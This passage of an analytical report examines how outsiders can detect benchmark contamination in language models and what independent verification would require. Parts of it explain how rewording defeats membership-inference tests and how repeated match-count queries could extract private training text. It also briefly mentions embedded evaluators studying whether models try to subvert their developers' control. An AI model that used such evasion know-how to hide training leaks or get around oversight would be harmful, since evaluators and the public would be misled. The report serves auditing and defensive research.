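This evidence makes it unlikely that developers routinely hide the contamination they find. It is little help in estimating how often they choose favourable settings, since a developer can disclose one leak and still present another analysis as favourably as possible.

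### Why a report cannot settle the question

Suppose a developer reports a 13-gram search, 1% of items flagged and an EPG of 0.1 points. Honest error, favourable choice, deliberate evasion or a clean benchmark could each have produced those figures. If the figures are about equally likely under all four explanations, they should not change the reader's view of which one is true.

A change of method is just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues cite OpenAI's different contamination rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a sign of inconsistency even within one group. The later rule needed less computation, which is enough to explain the change. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* would read the same if OpenAI had tried several rules and chosen the one that flagged the fewest items.

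An outsider who found reworded test items in the training data would know that the score was suspect, but not necessarily whether anyone had meant to inflate it. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that such items can enter innocently, for example in text generated by another company's contaminated model. With Soofi S, honest error is a convincing explanation because the developers described how their software made the mistake and because the software also let in benchmarks they did not use.

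Most reports give much less information. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato describe an audit of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only two fully described how direct leaks had been handled, and six more mentioned this without enough detail. The coders looked at one evaluation per document, so some documents may contain more detail elsewhere.

The researchers propose a standard disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, because demanding certainty would penalise candid developers. A developer who answers "unknown" should say whether nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. The form makes omissions obvious, but it cannot expose false statements because it relies on the developer's word.

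Developers who publish their training data are more likely to have leaks exposed than those who keep it secret. Outsiders found the leaks in Olmo 3 and Soofi S because they could search the data. Suppose that 30 out of 100 open developers and 30 out of 100 closed ones have a serious leak, and that outsiders discover 80% of the open developers' leaks but only 5% of the closed developers'. The public would then hear of 24 open developers with leaks and only one or two closed ones, even though both groups were equally careless. Among developers with no known leak, about 8% of the open ones would have an undiscovered one, compared with 29% of the closed ones. A clean record is therefore much better evidence that a developer has no leak when outsiders have been able to search the data.

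## What outsiders can test without the training data

When a developer keeps its corpus private, outsiders can still test the model itself. The crudest check is whether it recites test items, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did, but a model can learn from a leak without being able to recite it. A subtler test looks for signs of exposure in the probabilities the model assigns to a benchmark's text. Another checks whether the model's benchmark score is too high by comparing it with its score on new questions of the same kind. Exposure doesn't always raise a score, and a score can be too high for other reasons, so a positive result on one of these two tests doesn't imply a positive result on the other.

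### Membership inference

In pre-training, a model learns to assign a high probability to each next token of its training text. In membership inference, an auditor measures the probability the model assigns to a text and, if it is above some threshold, concludes that the text was in the corpus. But a sentence like "A bakery sells 48 loaves of bread on Monday" is easy to predict whether or not it was in the corpus. Auditors try to correct for this, for example by subtracting a second model's result or by looking only at the least likely tokens.

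In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five such methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is public and has a held-out portion, so they knew which texts the models had seen. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Except on computer code, no method reached 0.6, and on the Pile as a whole the best result for the largest model was 0.56. At that AUC, if scores for seen and unseen texts are normally distributed with equal variance, an auditor who accepts false alarms on 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 8% of seen ones.

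One reason the methods did not work better is that models usually see each text about once, among many others. The methods worked better on models that had made several passes over their data. Another reason is that unseen texts usually share wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data. Duan and colleagues point out that in earlier work with better results, the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so the methods may have detected only the difference in date. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with last month's news could likewise mistake a difference in date for evidence of contamination.

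Rewording defeats these methods. When the team changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training texts, the methods classed the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. An auditor who tested the original bakery problem would therefore probably miss a model trained on the retyped forum post.

More computation improves membership inference only a little. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the strongest known methods to models of up to a billion parameters. The method requires training many comparison models, yet its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

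Testing many texts together is more promising, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues. On the same assumptions as before, an AUC of 0.56 means that seen texts score on average about 0.21 standard deviations higher than unseen ones, which is too small a gap to show whether a single item was seen. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items, however, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.045 standard deviations, so the gap is nearly five standard errors. The auditor needs 1,000 unseen items that resemble the benchmark in every other way, because a small difference in style or date could produce the same gap.

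### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that uses the order of the benchmark's items, so it needs no comparison items. Suppose a public file lists the bakery problem first, then one about trains, then one about paint. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has learned the file may assign it a higher probability than other orders, but there is no reason to expect this from a model that has never seen the file.

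The auditor computes the log probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in *m* random orders. If *k* of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

*p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)*

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, *p* is 0.01. Much smaller values would need an impractical number of shuffles, so the team also divides the benchmark into 50 blocks, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and runs a *t*-test on the 50 differences.

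The auditor's threshold is the significance level, which has a known meaning, unlike the cut-offs in most contamination tests. At 0.05, the test wrongly flags at most about 5% of the benchmarks that the model has not seen. An auditor who checks 20 benchmarks should still expect one false alarm, and needs a stricter level to avoid it. The guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If a benchmark groups similar questions together, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it.

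To measure the order test's sensitivity, Oren's team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets of up to about 1,000 items, with each set included between one and 100 times. The order test reliably detected the sets included ten or more times and sometimes detected one included only twice. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten copies of MATH barely changed the scores of small models, so the order test may well detect leaks too slight to matter. When Oren's team applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of contamination.

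That reassurance applies only when a benchmark leaks in its original order. The test would miss the forum post, which contains a single problem and so has no order to detect, and it would also miss a shuffled copy of the benchmark. Oren and colleagues built the test for benchmark files that get through a filter by accident, and they don't claim it would catch a developer who wanted to hide one.

### How examples change the model's confidence

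*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called CoDeC. The auditor records the average log probability of a benchmark item's tokens, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. The added item usually makes an unfamiliar item easier to predict. If the model already knows the benchmark's style and contents, the added item helps little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which the model becomes less confident.

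On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, against 76% to 90% for three older methods. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to classify than single texts. The seen datasets were mostly parts of large corpora, such as Wikipedia and code, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, a company's chat log and books newly added to the online library Project Gutenberg. Some of the separation may therefore reflect the kind of text rather than exposure to it. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they compare the same dataset before and after exposure. Each time the team fine-tuned a model on a dataset, the CoDeC score for that dataset rose above 90%.

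CoDeC can also detect training on paraphrased benchmark questions. Training on reworded MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score on the originals. But training on some MMLU questions also raised the score on others that the model had not seen. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned what the benchmark's questions are like, but does not prove that any particular question leaked. Such learning is contamination under some of the definitions discussed earlier and legitimate under others.

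The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning sign and 60–80% as ambiguous. Because varied datasets can approach 60% without any leak, the researchers also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. If the auditor adds labels such as "Question:", the score drops even for text that was in the training data. Larger models also tend to score lower, which the researchers attribute to less reliance on memory, so a low score for a large model is weak evidence that its training data is clean.

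### New questions of the same kind

An outsider testing a closed model may be unable to get the probabilities that these tests need. Many providers return them only for the few most likely next tokens, and some return none. Comparing scores requires only the model's answers.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Models' accuracy on this new set, GSM1k, was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral family did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

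A gap between scores on the old and new problems means little unless the two sets are equally hard. The team took unusual care to make them so, matching the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.

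These checks leave some doubt about whether GSM1k and GSM8K are equally hard. If 14 people took each timed test, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4, so the new problems could be somewhat harder or noticeably easier. Some models, especially Claude models, did better on GSM1k, which also suggests that it is slightly easier. If GSM1k is two points easier, a model whose GSM8K score is two points too high would show no gap between the two.

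Chance adds more uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that solves 80% of both sets, the gap between its scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An auditor who treats any gap above two points as overfitting would often wrongly flag clean models.

A model that scores as well on new problems as on GSM8K may still have had GSM8K in its training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model to do so, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. Even the weaker models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

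### Correcting for difficulty

Instead of making two benchmarks equally hard, an auditor can measure how much harder one is. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, run a set of reference models on both the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark, then fit a curve that predicts the first score from the second. The estimated inflation is

*δ = actual score on the original − score predicted from the comparison*

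In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark. Other models with that score would get about 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so *δ* is 35 points. Resampling both the questions and the reference models gives a *p*-value. The auditor must choose a significance level, the smallest *δ* that counts, and the reference models.

The comparison benchmark determines what kind of inflation ConStat can find. Rewordings of the original items expose a model that memorised their exact wording. New questions of the same kind also expose a model that trained on paraphrases. The team fine-tuned 61 models on original or reworded test items. With new questions, ConStat detected 98% of them, and its estimates closely matched the true effects. With rewordings, it detected 89% of the models that had trained on the original items.

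ConStat found that none of its own reference models did significantly worse on rewordings. With new questions, it estimated inflation of 7.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge and 8.3 for Mistral 7B on GSM8K. It estimated 3.6 points for the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, compared with the EPG of about 0.6 calculated earlier for Llama 2 70B. The methods measure different things, but one would expect ConStat's estimate to be larger if the clean subset still contained leaks.

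All these estimates are relative to the reference models. If those models' scores are typically five points too high, a model whose score is eight points too high will appear to be inflated by only three. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the new questions, which probably gives it an advantage over other models on them.

A third option is to compare a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on a different benchmark for the same skill, but the result is hard to interpret. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA result predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this was because MathQA required a single-token answer, which left no room for working.

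Testing a model on new questions of the same kind also can't reveal a gain from contamination if the gain extends to those questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries, scores on the other half rose almost as much, so a comparison with freshly written mysteries would probably have shown very little inflation. The rewritten CharXiv questions in Anthropic's system card have the same limitation, since most stayed close to the originals.

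Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, alter existing benchmark questions instead of writing new ones. Copies of a model delete parts of each question, reword it and add irrelevant details, and the same model then answers from their combined output. Several models scored higher this way than when they received the question intact, which the researchers took as a sign that fragments had triggered memories of the benchmark. But the intact question passed through only one copy, while the altered ones often passed through several, so the extra versions may have helped. The sample of 100 questions was also small.

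### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which removes much of the signal that likelihood tests depend on. The model produces its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct, so it can earn the reward without making the benchmark's text more probable.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added known test problems to the reinforcement learning stage and tried five existing detection methods, all of which performed close to chance. Their own method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to give a different solution. If the model's uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern both times, it may have settled on one rewarded path. The average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, better than the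 older methods but too low to label individual items reliably. Some samples were tiny, with only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems from each AIME. The method works almost as well with only the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step, which some closed models provide.

CoDeC fails on at least one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, seen or not, because it tended to end the text and start reasoning or chatting. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that newer models reason too well for output-based tests to distinguish recall from reasoning. Comparisons of scores on old and new questions are less affected by the training method, but they lose power when a model solves nearly all of both.

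### What the tests can say about a clean score

| Test | Does it find reworded leaks? | Does it need token probabilities? | Threshold the auditor sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Rarely | Yes | Likelihood above which a text counts as seen |
| Item order | Not if items leaked singly or out of order | Yes | Significance level |
| CoDeC | Yes | Yes | Share of items that lose confidence, such as 80% |
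| GSM1k | Yes, unless the gain extends to new problems | No | Gap that counts as overfitting |
| ConStat | Yes, with new questions | No | Smallest inflation that counts, and significance level |
| Self-Critique | Unclear | Yes, but only the top few | Similarity between the two solutions |

When developers call a score clean, they may mean that no test items were in the corpus. Outsiders can sometimes disprove this, most convincingly with the item-order test, but they can't confirm it. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items have leaked, and an auditor uses a test with an AUC of 0.70, set to flag 5% of unseen items. Under the earlier assumption about normal curves, the test would flag about 18% of the leaked items. If the test doesn't flag an item, the probability that it leaked falls only from 30% to 27%.

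The developer may instead mean that leaks did not raise the score. Comparing results on the benchmark with results on new questions can support this claim as well as refute it. If GSM1k and GSM8K are equally hard, a gap of zero with a standard error of 1.6 points makes inflation of more than about three points unlikely, whatever *n* or threshold the developer used in its own search. A large gap would outweigh an EPG near zero, because the comparison does not depend on finding the leaked items. But a large gap would not prove that the developer had lied about its data, since choosing between model versions by their benchmark scores can also inflate the result.

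Auditors can also bias results by trying several thresholds or sets of reference models and publishing only the most damaging result, just as a developer can publish only the most flattering one. They should therefore settle these choices before seeing any scores. New questions also become less useful over time because models may train on them. To test closed models, Zhang's team had to send GSM1k to the companies that ran them and trust those companies not to train on it. The team also promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and a model trained after that may have seen both GSM8k and GSM1k.

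## What independent verification would require

Outsiders need evidence about a model's training data to confirm that it contained no test items, and most developers publish none. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examines the flagship models of 30 developers that report results on public benchmarks. Nine had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap. Four of them had released their training data, and five had described how they measured the overlap and given the results. Three of the nine published this information only after the researchers contacted them.

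The researchers want every developer to publish overlap figures for the public benchmarks it reports, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. But they let each developer use "its preferred method", which can be the most flattering one. In their own example, OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination, but GPT-4 later turned out to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. They still count GPT-4 among the nine models that pass, because OpenAI had published an analysis.

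A contamination figure that outsiders could rely on would have to meet five stricter requirements.

### Settings fixed before anyone sees the scores

A developer that tries 20 combinations of settings can publish the one with the smallest estimated performance gain (EPG). To rule this out, the developer would write all its settings into a file before scoring the model and publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After the release it would publish the file, and anyone could check it against the hash. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. Model developers do not appear to publish such hashes yet.

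A developer could game this scheme by registering 20 files and revealing only one. The register therefore has to be public and show every entry, so that readers can see that the other 19 were not revealed.

Registration also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient rule, such as a 13-word search, from the start. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the rule. Zhang and colleagues tried to arrange this by proposing a protocol with shared benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers blame on a lack of incentives. A threshold sweep is easier to get because it needs no agreement between companies, but it covers only one setting.

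### A label and a result for every item

If a developer reports only the estimated performance gain (EPG) and the percentage of items flagged, readers cannot try another threshold, calculate the uncertainty or check whether the flagged items were easier. They could do all three if the developer also published a small spreadsheet with one row per benchmark item, giving its contamination score, its longest match, the training stage where the match occurred and whether the model answered correctly.

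Comparing a model's results with those of an older model trained before the benchmark came out can help separate the effect of a leak from differences in difficulty, but it requires knowing which items the developer flagged. Suppose the newer model solves 80% of the flagged items and 60% of the clean ones, while the older model solves 55% and 40%. The flagged items were 15 points easier for the older model, which could not have seen them, so a leak could account for only about 5 points of the newer model's 20-point gap. This estimate is rough because the same difference in difficulty may affect a weak model's score and a strong model's score by different amounts.

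Existing public records report contamination as percentages. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a database to which anyone can submit evidence of contamination. By June 2024 it had 566 entries from 23 contributors. Each entry estimates how much of a test set had leaked into a particular corpus or model. Where the corpus is private, the evidence usually comes from the developer's own technical report. The organisers warn that the entries rest on such different methods that they are "hardly comparable". Readers can use the database to learn that a benchmark has a problem, but not to re-score a model.

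### A search of every training stage

Olmo 3's developers had filtered much of their data, but exact copies of a benchmark still got into the reinforcement-learning set. A search has to cover every stage of training to prevent this. But Zhang and colleagues note that public reports often leave unclear what counts as the training set, and they suspect that some companies don't keep a good internal record of it either. A developer would have to start by listing every dataset used at every stage. For reinforcement learning, the list should include the task prompts, reference answers and grading programs, because a benchmark item can appear in any of them.

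Cost is a weak reason to skip the search. *Infini-gram mini* reports indexing 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors, and estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. If such a machine rents for $15 an hour, the first job would cost about $18,000 and the second about $430,000. The index is less than half the size of the text, and a search for a short string takes under half a second.

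Searching by meaning costs more. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes. At that rate, 46 terabytes would take about 68,000 processor-hours, or roughly $200,000 at $3 an hour. Most academic groups can't afford that, though it is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Outsiders can check for contamination themselves when the training corpus is open. They can choose their own n-gram length, inspect the matching documents, and repeat the search when a better method appears. Of the 30 developers in the 2024 survey, only the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, Together AI and the BigCode project made this possible.

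Anyone without access to a developer's training data can search public web data as the nearest substitute. Infini-gram mini's online bulletin covers 24 benchmarks, and anyone can add another by uploading a file or naming a public dataset. A match shows that a developer could easily have collected the item, but not that any particular developer did, because closed developers filter the web heavily and add licensed and synthetic text that outsiders can't search.

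### Known leaks, planted to test the search

When a developer's contamination search finds nothing, the corpus may be clean or the search may have missed leaks. An auditor can tell which by planting leaks. The auditor writes 400 new items in the style of the benchmark, so that no earlier copies exist, and adds 300 of them to a copy of the corpus that the developer will search but not train on: 100 word for word, 100 with small changes, and 100 fully reworded. The auditor leaves out the other 100 to measure false positives. The developer then runs its usual search for all 400 without knowing which group each item belongs to.

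If the search finds 60 of the 100 retyped items, its estimated detection rate for leaks of that kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a search that misses 3% of leaks would find 100 out of 100 about one time in 20.

Detection rates also make an EPG much easier to interpret. Let *c* be the share of the benchmark that the search flags and *s* the share of leaked items that it finds. If leaked and unleaked items are equally hard, the formulas for re-scoring on the clean subset combine to give

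*true inflation = EPG × (1 − c) ÷ (s − c)*

Suppose a developer flags 10% of a benchmark (*c*) as contaminated and reports an estimated performance gain (EPG) of 0.5 points. If its search finds 90% of leaks (*s*), the true inflation of the score is about 0.6 points. If the search finds only 20%, the inflation is 4.5 points. The formula works only when *s* is larger than *c*.

The weak point is that *s* depends on the mix of leak types in the corpus, which nobody knows. The developer should therefore report a rate for each type instead of an average, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the mix.

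Some teams already measure parts of this. NVIDIA tested its language-model judge on altered test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their judge's decisions with those labels. The judge recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs, but it missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one problem was a more general version of the other and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Both teams tested only the judge, not the whole search, so their figures leave out duplicates that never reach the judge. Both also wrote their own tests. An outsider should do the planting, because a developer who knows what the planted items look like can adjust the search to find them.

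### Proof that the searched corpus is the training corpus

None of this helps if the developer searched one corpus and trained on another. That could happen by accident, because training mixtures change up to the last moment. The Infini-gram mini bulletin lists 2.7% of SQuAD as dirty in Common Crawl's January 2025 snapshot and 33.0% in the February one. A developer who searched the January snapshot and then trained on February's would understate SQuAD's contamination by a factor of about 12.

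A simple part of the remedy is for the developer to publish a single hash of the corpus before training. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This hash reveals nothing useful about the text, but it changes if anyone adds, removes or edits a document. An auditor who later searches the corpus can recompute the hash to confirm that the documents are the same ones.

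This proves that the corpus has not changed, but not that the model was trained on it and nothing else. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check that, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can repeat a stretch of training from one checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next one. Because a model briefly fits text it has just seen better than other text, the verifier can also check whether the declared data came just before a given checkpoint.

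These checks are better at catching large substitutions than very small additions such as a leaked benchmark. GSM8K's entire test set is well under a million tokens, less than a large model can process in a single training step. Suppose the developer divides the training run into 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50 of them, using 5% of the original compute. The auditor has a 5% chance of repeating a segment with leaked items if they are all in one segment, and about a 40% chance if they are spread over ten. Even for the ten-segment leak, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the training run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

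Repeated runs of a large computation on many processors also never match exactly, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a small leak may cause a difference no larger than those. Of the five requirements, this is the furthest from routine use. For now, an outsider who wants to know whether the hash belongs to the real training data has to read the company's training logs or take its word.

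### Benchmarks that a third party keeps secret

Secret test items avoid most of these problems, since a developer can hardly train on questions it has never had. SQuAD has a hidden test set, and the data company Scale runs leaderboards on private questions. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the public must then rely on one organisation's judgement that a private test is sound, unless that organisation shares it with a trustworthy third party. By contrast, OpenAI could find the mistakes in SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were available to read.

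A private test set also becomes less secret as it is used. Testing a closed model, as with GSM1k, means sending the questions to its developer, and stored evaluation prompts are one way test items reach training data. The test set's holder could ask to run the model on its own machines, which few companies would allow, or retire each question once a developer has received it. Replacing questions regularly, as the benchmark LiveBench does, costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's.

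A secret benchmark can show that a score on a public one is inflated only if the two are equally hard, which took a lot of work to arrange for GSM1k. A benchmark maker who plans ahead can get the same result without that work by writing 2,000 items, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. Because the split is random, the halves should be equally hard apart from chance differences. For a model that solves 80% of the items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a much larger gap is strong evidence that publication raised the model's score on that half. The test would miss gains that spread to unseen items of the same benchmark, as those from the reworded mysteries did.

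### What the embedded evaluators can see

In autumn 2026, two of the largest developers began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. This could in principle meet most of the requirements without the developers having to publish training data.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, employee-like access to assess the risks of building the models. Anthropic mentions training information only as an example of what it can't make public because it is commercially sensitive. It doesn't rule out METR examining the training data, but it doesn't promise a search of that data either, and checking for benchmark contamination is not part of the stated purpose.

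A report from the following month shows how much such access can add to public knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report. White wrote that the redactions protect information that could help competitors, and accepted that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

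Developers should find it easier to report on contamination than on research speed, because the important evidence is a few detection rates and a list of flagged questions from a public benchmark. Neither would help a competitor build a better model.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors. It says they can receive "training and evaluation data" where their particular evaluation needs it, according to the text quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table shows how this applies to each assessor.

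| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Training data in the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | "Relevant training data" |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement-learning run, and a test of monitoring | Samples of the model's attempts at tasks during that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training runs, but no corpus |
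| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Not specified |

None of these tasks involves checking benchmark scores for contamination. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), all four questions for its team of six concern subversion. The access is also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. It also states that Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

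Some of the terms would suit a contamination audit. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under similar terms, an audit's readers would at least know that the auditor had asked for the reinforcement-learning data and not received it.

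Apollo's pilot also weakens the argument that training data is too sensitive for any outsider to see. If a company can show relevant parts of the data to people investigating subversion, it can let them, or others on the same terms, search for test questions. But an audit would need much broader access than Apollo has, because an assessor who sees only the data the company considers relevant cannot rule out a leak in the rest.

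### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, developers name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. The template does not cover overlap with benchmarks.

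The summary can still help if it names a public dataset, because outsiders can search that dataset for test items, as Yang and colleagues did with MathInstruct. The name of a web domain is much less useful, because a homework site may have millions of pages and the summary doesn't show which ones the developer kept.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers in more detail how they obtained and processed their data. But this documentation is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model, and the Code only encourages developers to consider making it public. Its safety chapter calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations from the developers of the most capable models. A leaked test would hardly meet that standard, but the chapter applies to tests for serious risks, not to the scores in a product announcement. In the United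 States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on evaluation is voluntary, so a developer there can ignore it and still advertise its scores.

### Trade secrets, copyright and leaking the test

Developers have good reason to keep their corpora private, because the choice and mixture of data is a large part of what distinguishes one company's model from another's. Most of the requirements can be met without publishing the corpus, though. Registered settings, item labels and detection rates reveal little about where the text came from.

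A developer could also offer a search service that accepts a benchmark and returns only the matches. *Infini-gram mini* already separates counting a string from retrieving the documents around it, so a company could allow counting and block retrieval.

Match counts alone can reveal the text of a document. Someone who knows one sentence of it could try every possible next character, keep one that still has a match, and repeat. With about 100 common characters to try each time, recovering a page of 3,000 characters would take at most 300,000 queries, which a program could easily send. The company can prevent this by accepting only complete benchmarks from a public list and returning one score per item instead of a count for every string. It would also have to limit how often anyone can submit a slightly changed version of a benchmark.

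Copyright is a more awkward objection, because test items sometimes quote protected works. Zhang and colleagues list the kinds of text that benchmarks share with the Pile, including news articles in CivilComments, song lyrics in a set of tweets, and passages from books in NarrativeQA. A match on such an item could suggest that a particular book was in the corpus, and its publisher might sue, so a lawyer would have good reason to advise against answering. But the problem arises mainly where benchmarks borrow existing text, so it doesn't justify withholding results for GSM8K, whose makers had the problems written for the benchmark.

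The maker of a secret benchmark worries instead that a search will reveal the questions to the developer. Sending hashes in place of the questions partly solves this. For the bakery problem, which has 12 different runs of 13 words, the benchmark maker sends only the 12 hashes. The developer hashes every 13-word run in its corpus, and the two sides compare hashes. Guessing 13 words from a hash is practically impossible unless they are already in the corpus, so the developer can recover only text it already has. Like any 13-word search, this method misses the retyped forum post and paraphrases.

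Some contamination checks require someone to compare readable questions with readable training data in a place that both the developer and the holder of the questions trust. An embedded assessor could make the comparison, but according to Transluce, OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure that assessors use on site, so the secret questions would have to go on the developer's own equipment. The audit therefore needs a machine that neither party controls alone.

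A developer could also leave contaminated documents out of the search service's index, and outsiders could not tell from the search results. The published hash of the corpus and an outsider's planted items would make this much harder, so the requirements work better together.

### What a developer could publish now

Proof of training data will take more research, and broad access for auditors depends on negotiation. A developer that already runs a contamination search could publish the following with its next model, using data and tools that it has:

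- an inventory of all training stages and datasets, by size, marking each as searched, not searched or unknown
- the complete settings and code of the search, the date the developer fixed them, and the results at any other settings it tried
- for every public benchmark it reports, the number of flagged items and the scores on both groups, with a confidence interval for the EPG, at every threshold
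- a file with the contamination score and the model's result for each item
- detection rates for copied, retyped, reworded and translated leaks, and the false-positive rate, with the name of whoever planted them
- a hash of the searched corpus, and whether the final training data had the same one
- what any outside assessor asked to see and did not get

An entry for an invented benchmark might read:

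> The benchmark has 1,000 items. We searched all fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and 98% of pre-training data; we no longer hold the other 2%. Before scoring, we registered a rule that used 8-word matches, a minimum count of 1 and a threshold of 0.4. It flagged 80 items. The model scored 71.0 on the whole benchmark, 82.5 on flagged items and 70.0 on the rest. The estimated performance gain (EPG), which is the whole-benchmark score minus the score on unflagged items, was 1.0 (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). A later run with 13-word matches gave an EPG of 0.2. We also planted leaks to test the search, which found 98 of 100 copied items, 50 of 100 retyped items and 4 of 100 reworded items.

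A reader can use the formula for planted leaks to interpret the EPG of 1.0. The score is about 1 point too high if all the real leaks were exact copies, and about 2.2 points too high if they were all retyped. If they were reworded, the developer has no evidence of whether the score is too high, because the search found reworded leaks less often than it flagged items in general.
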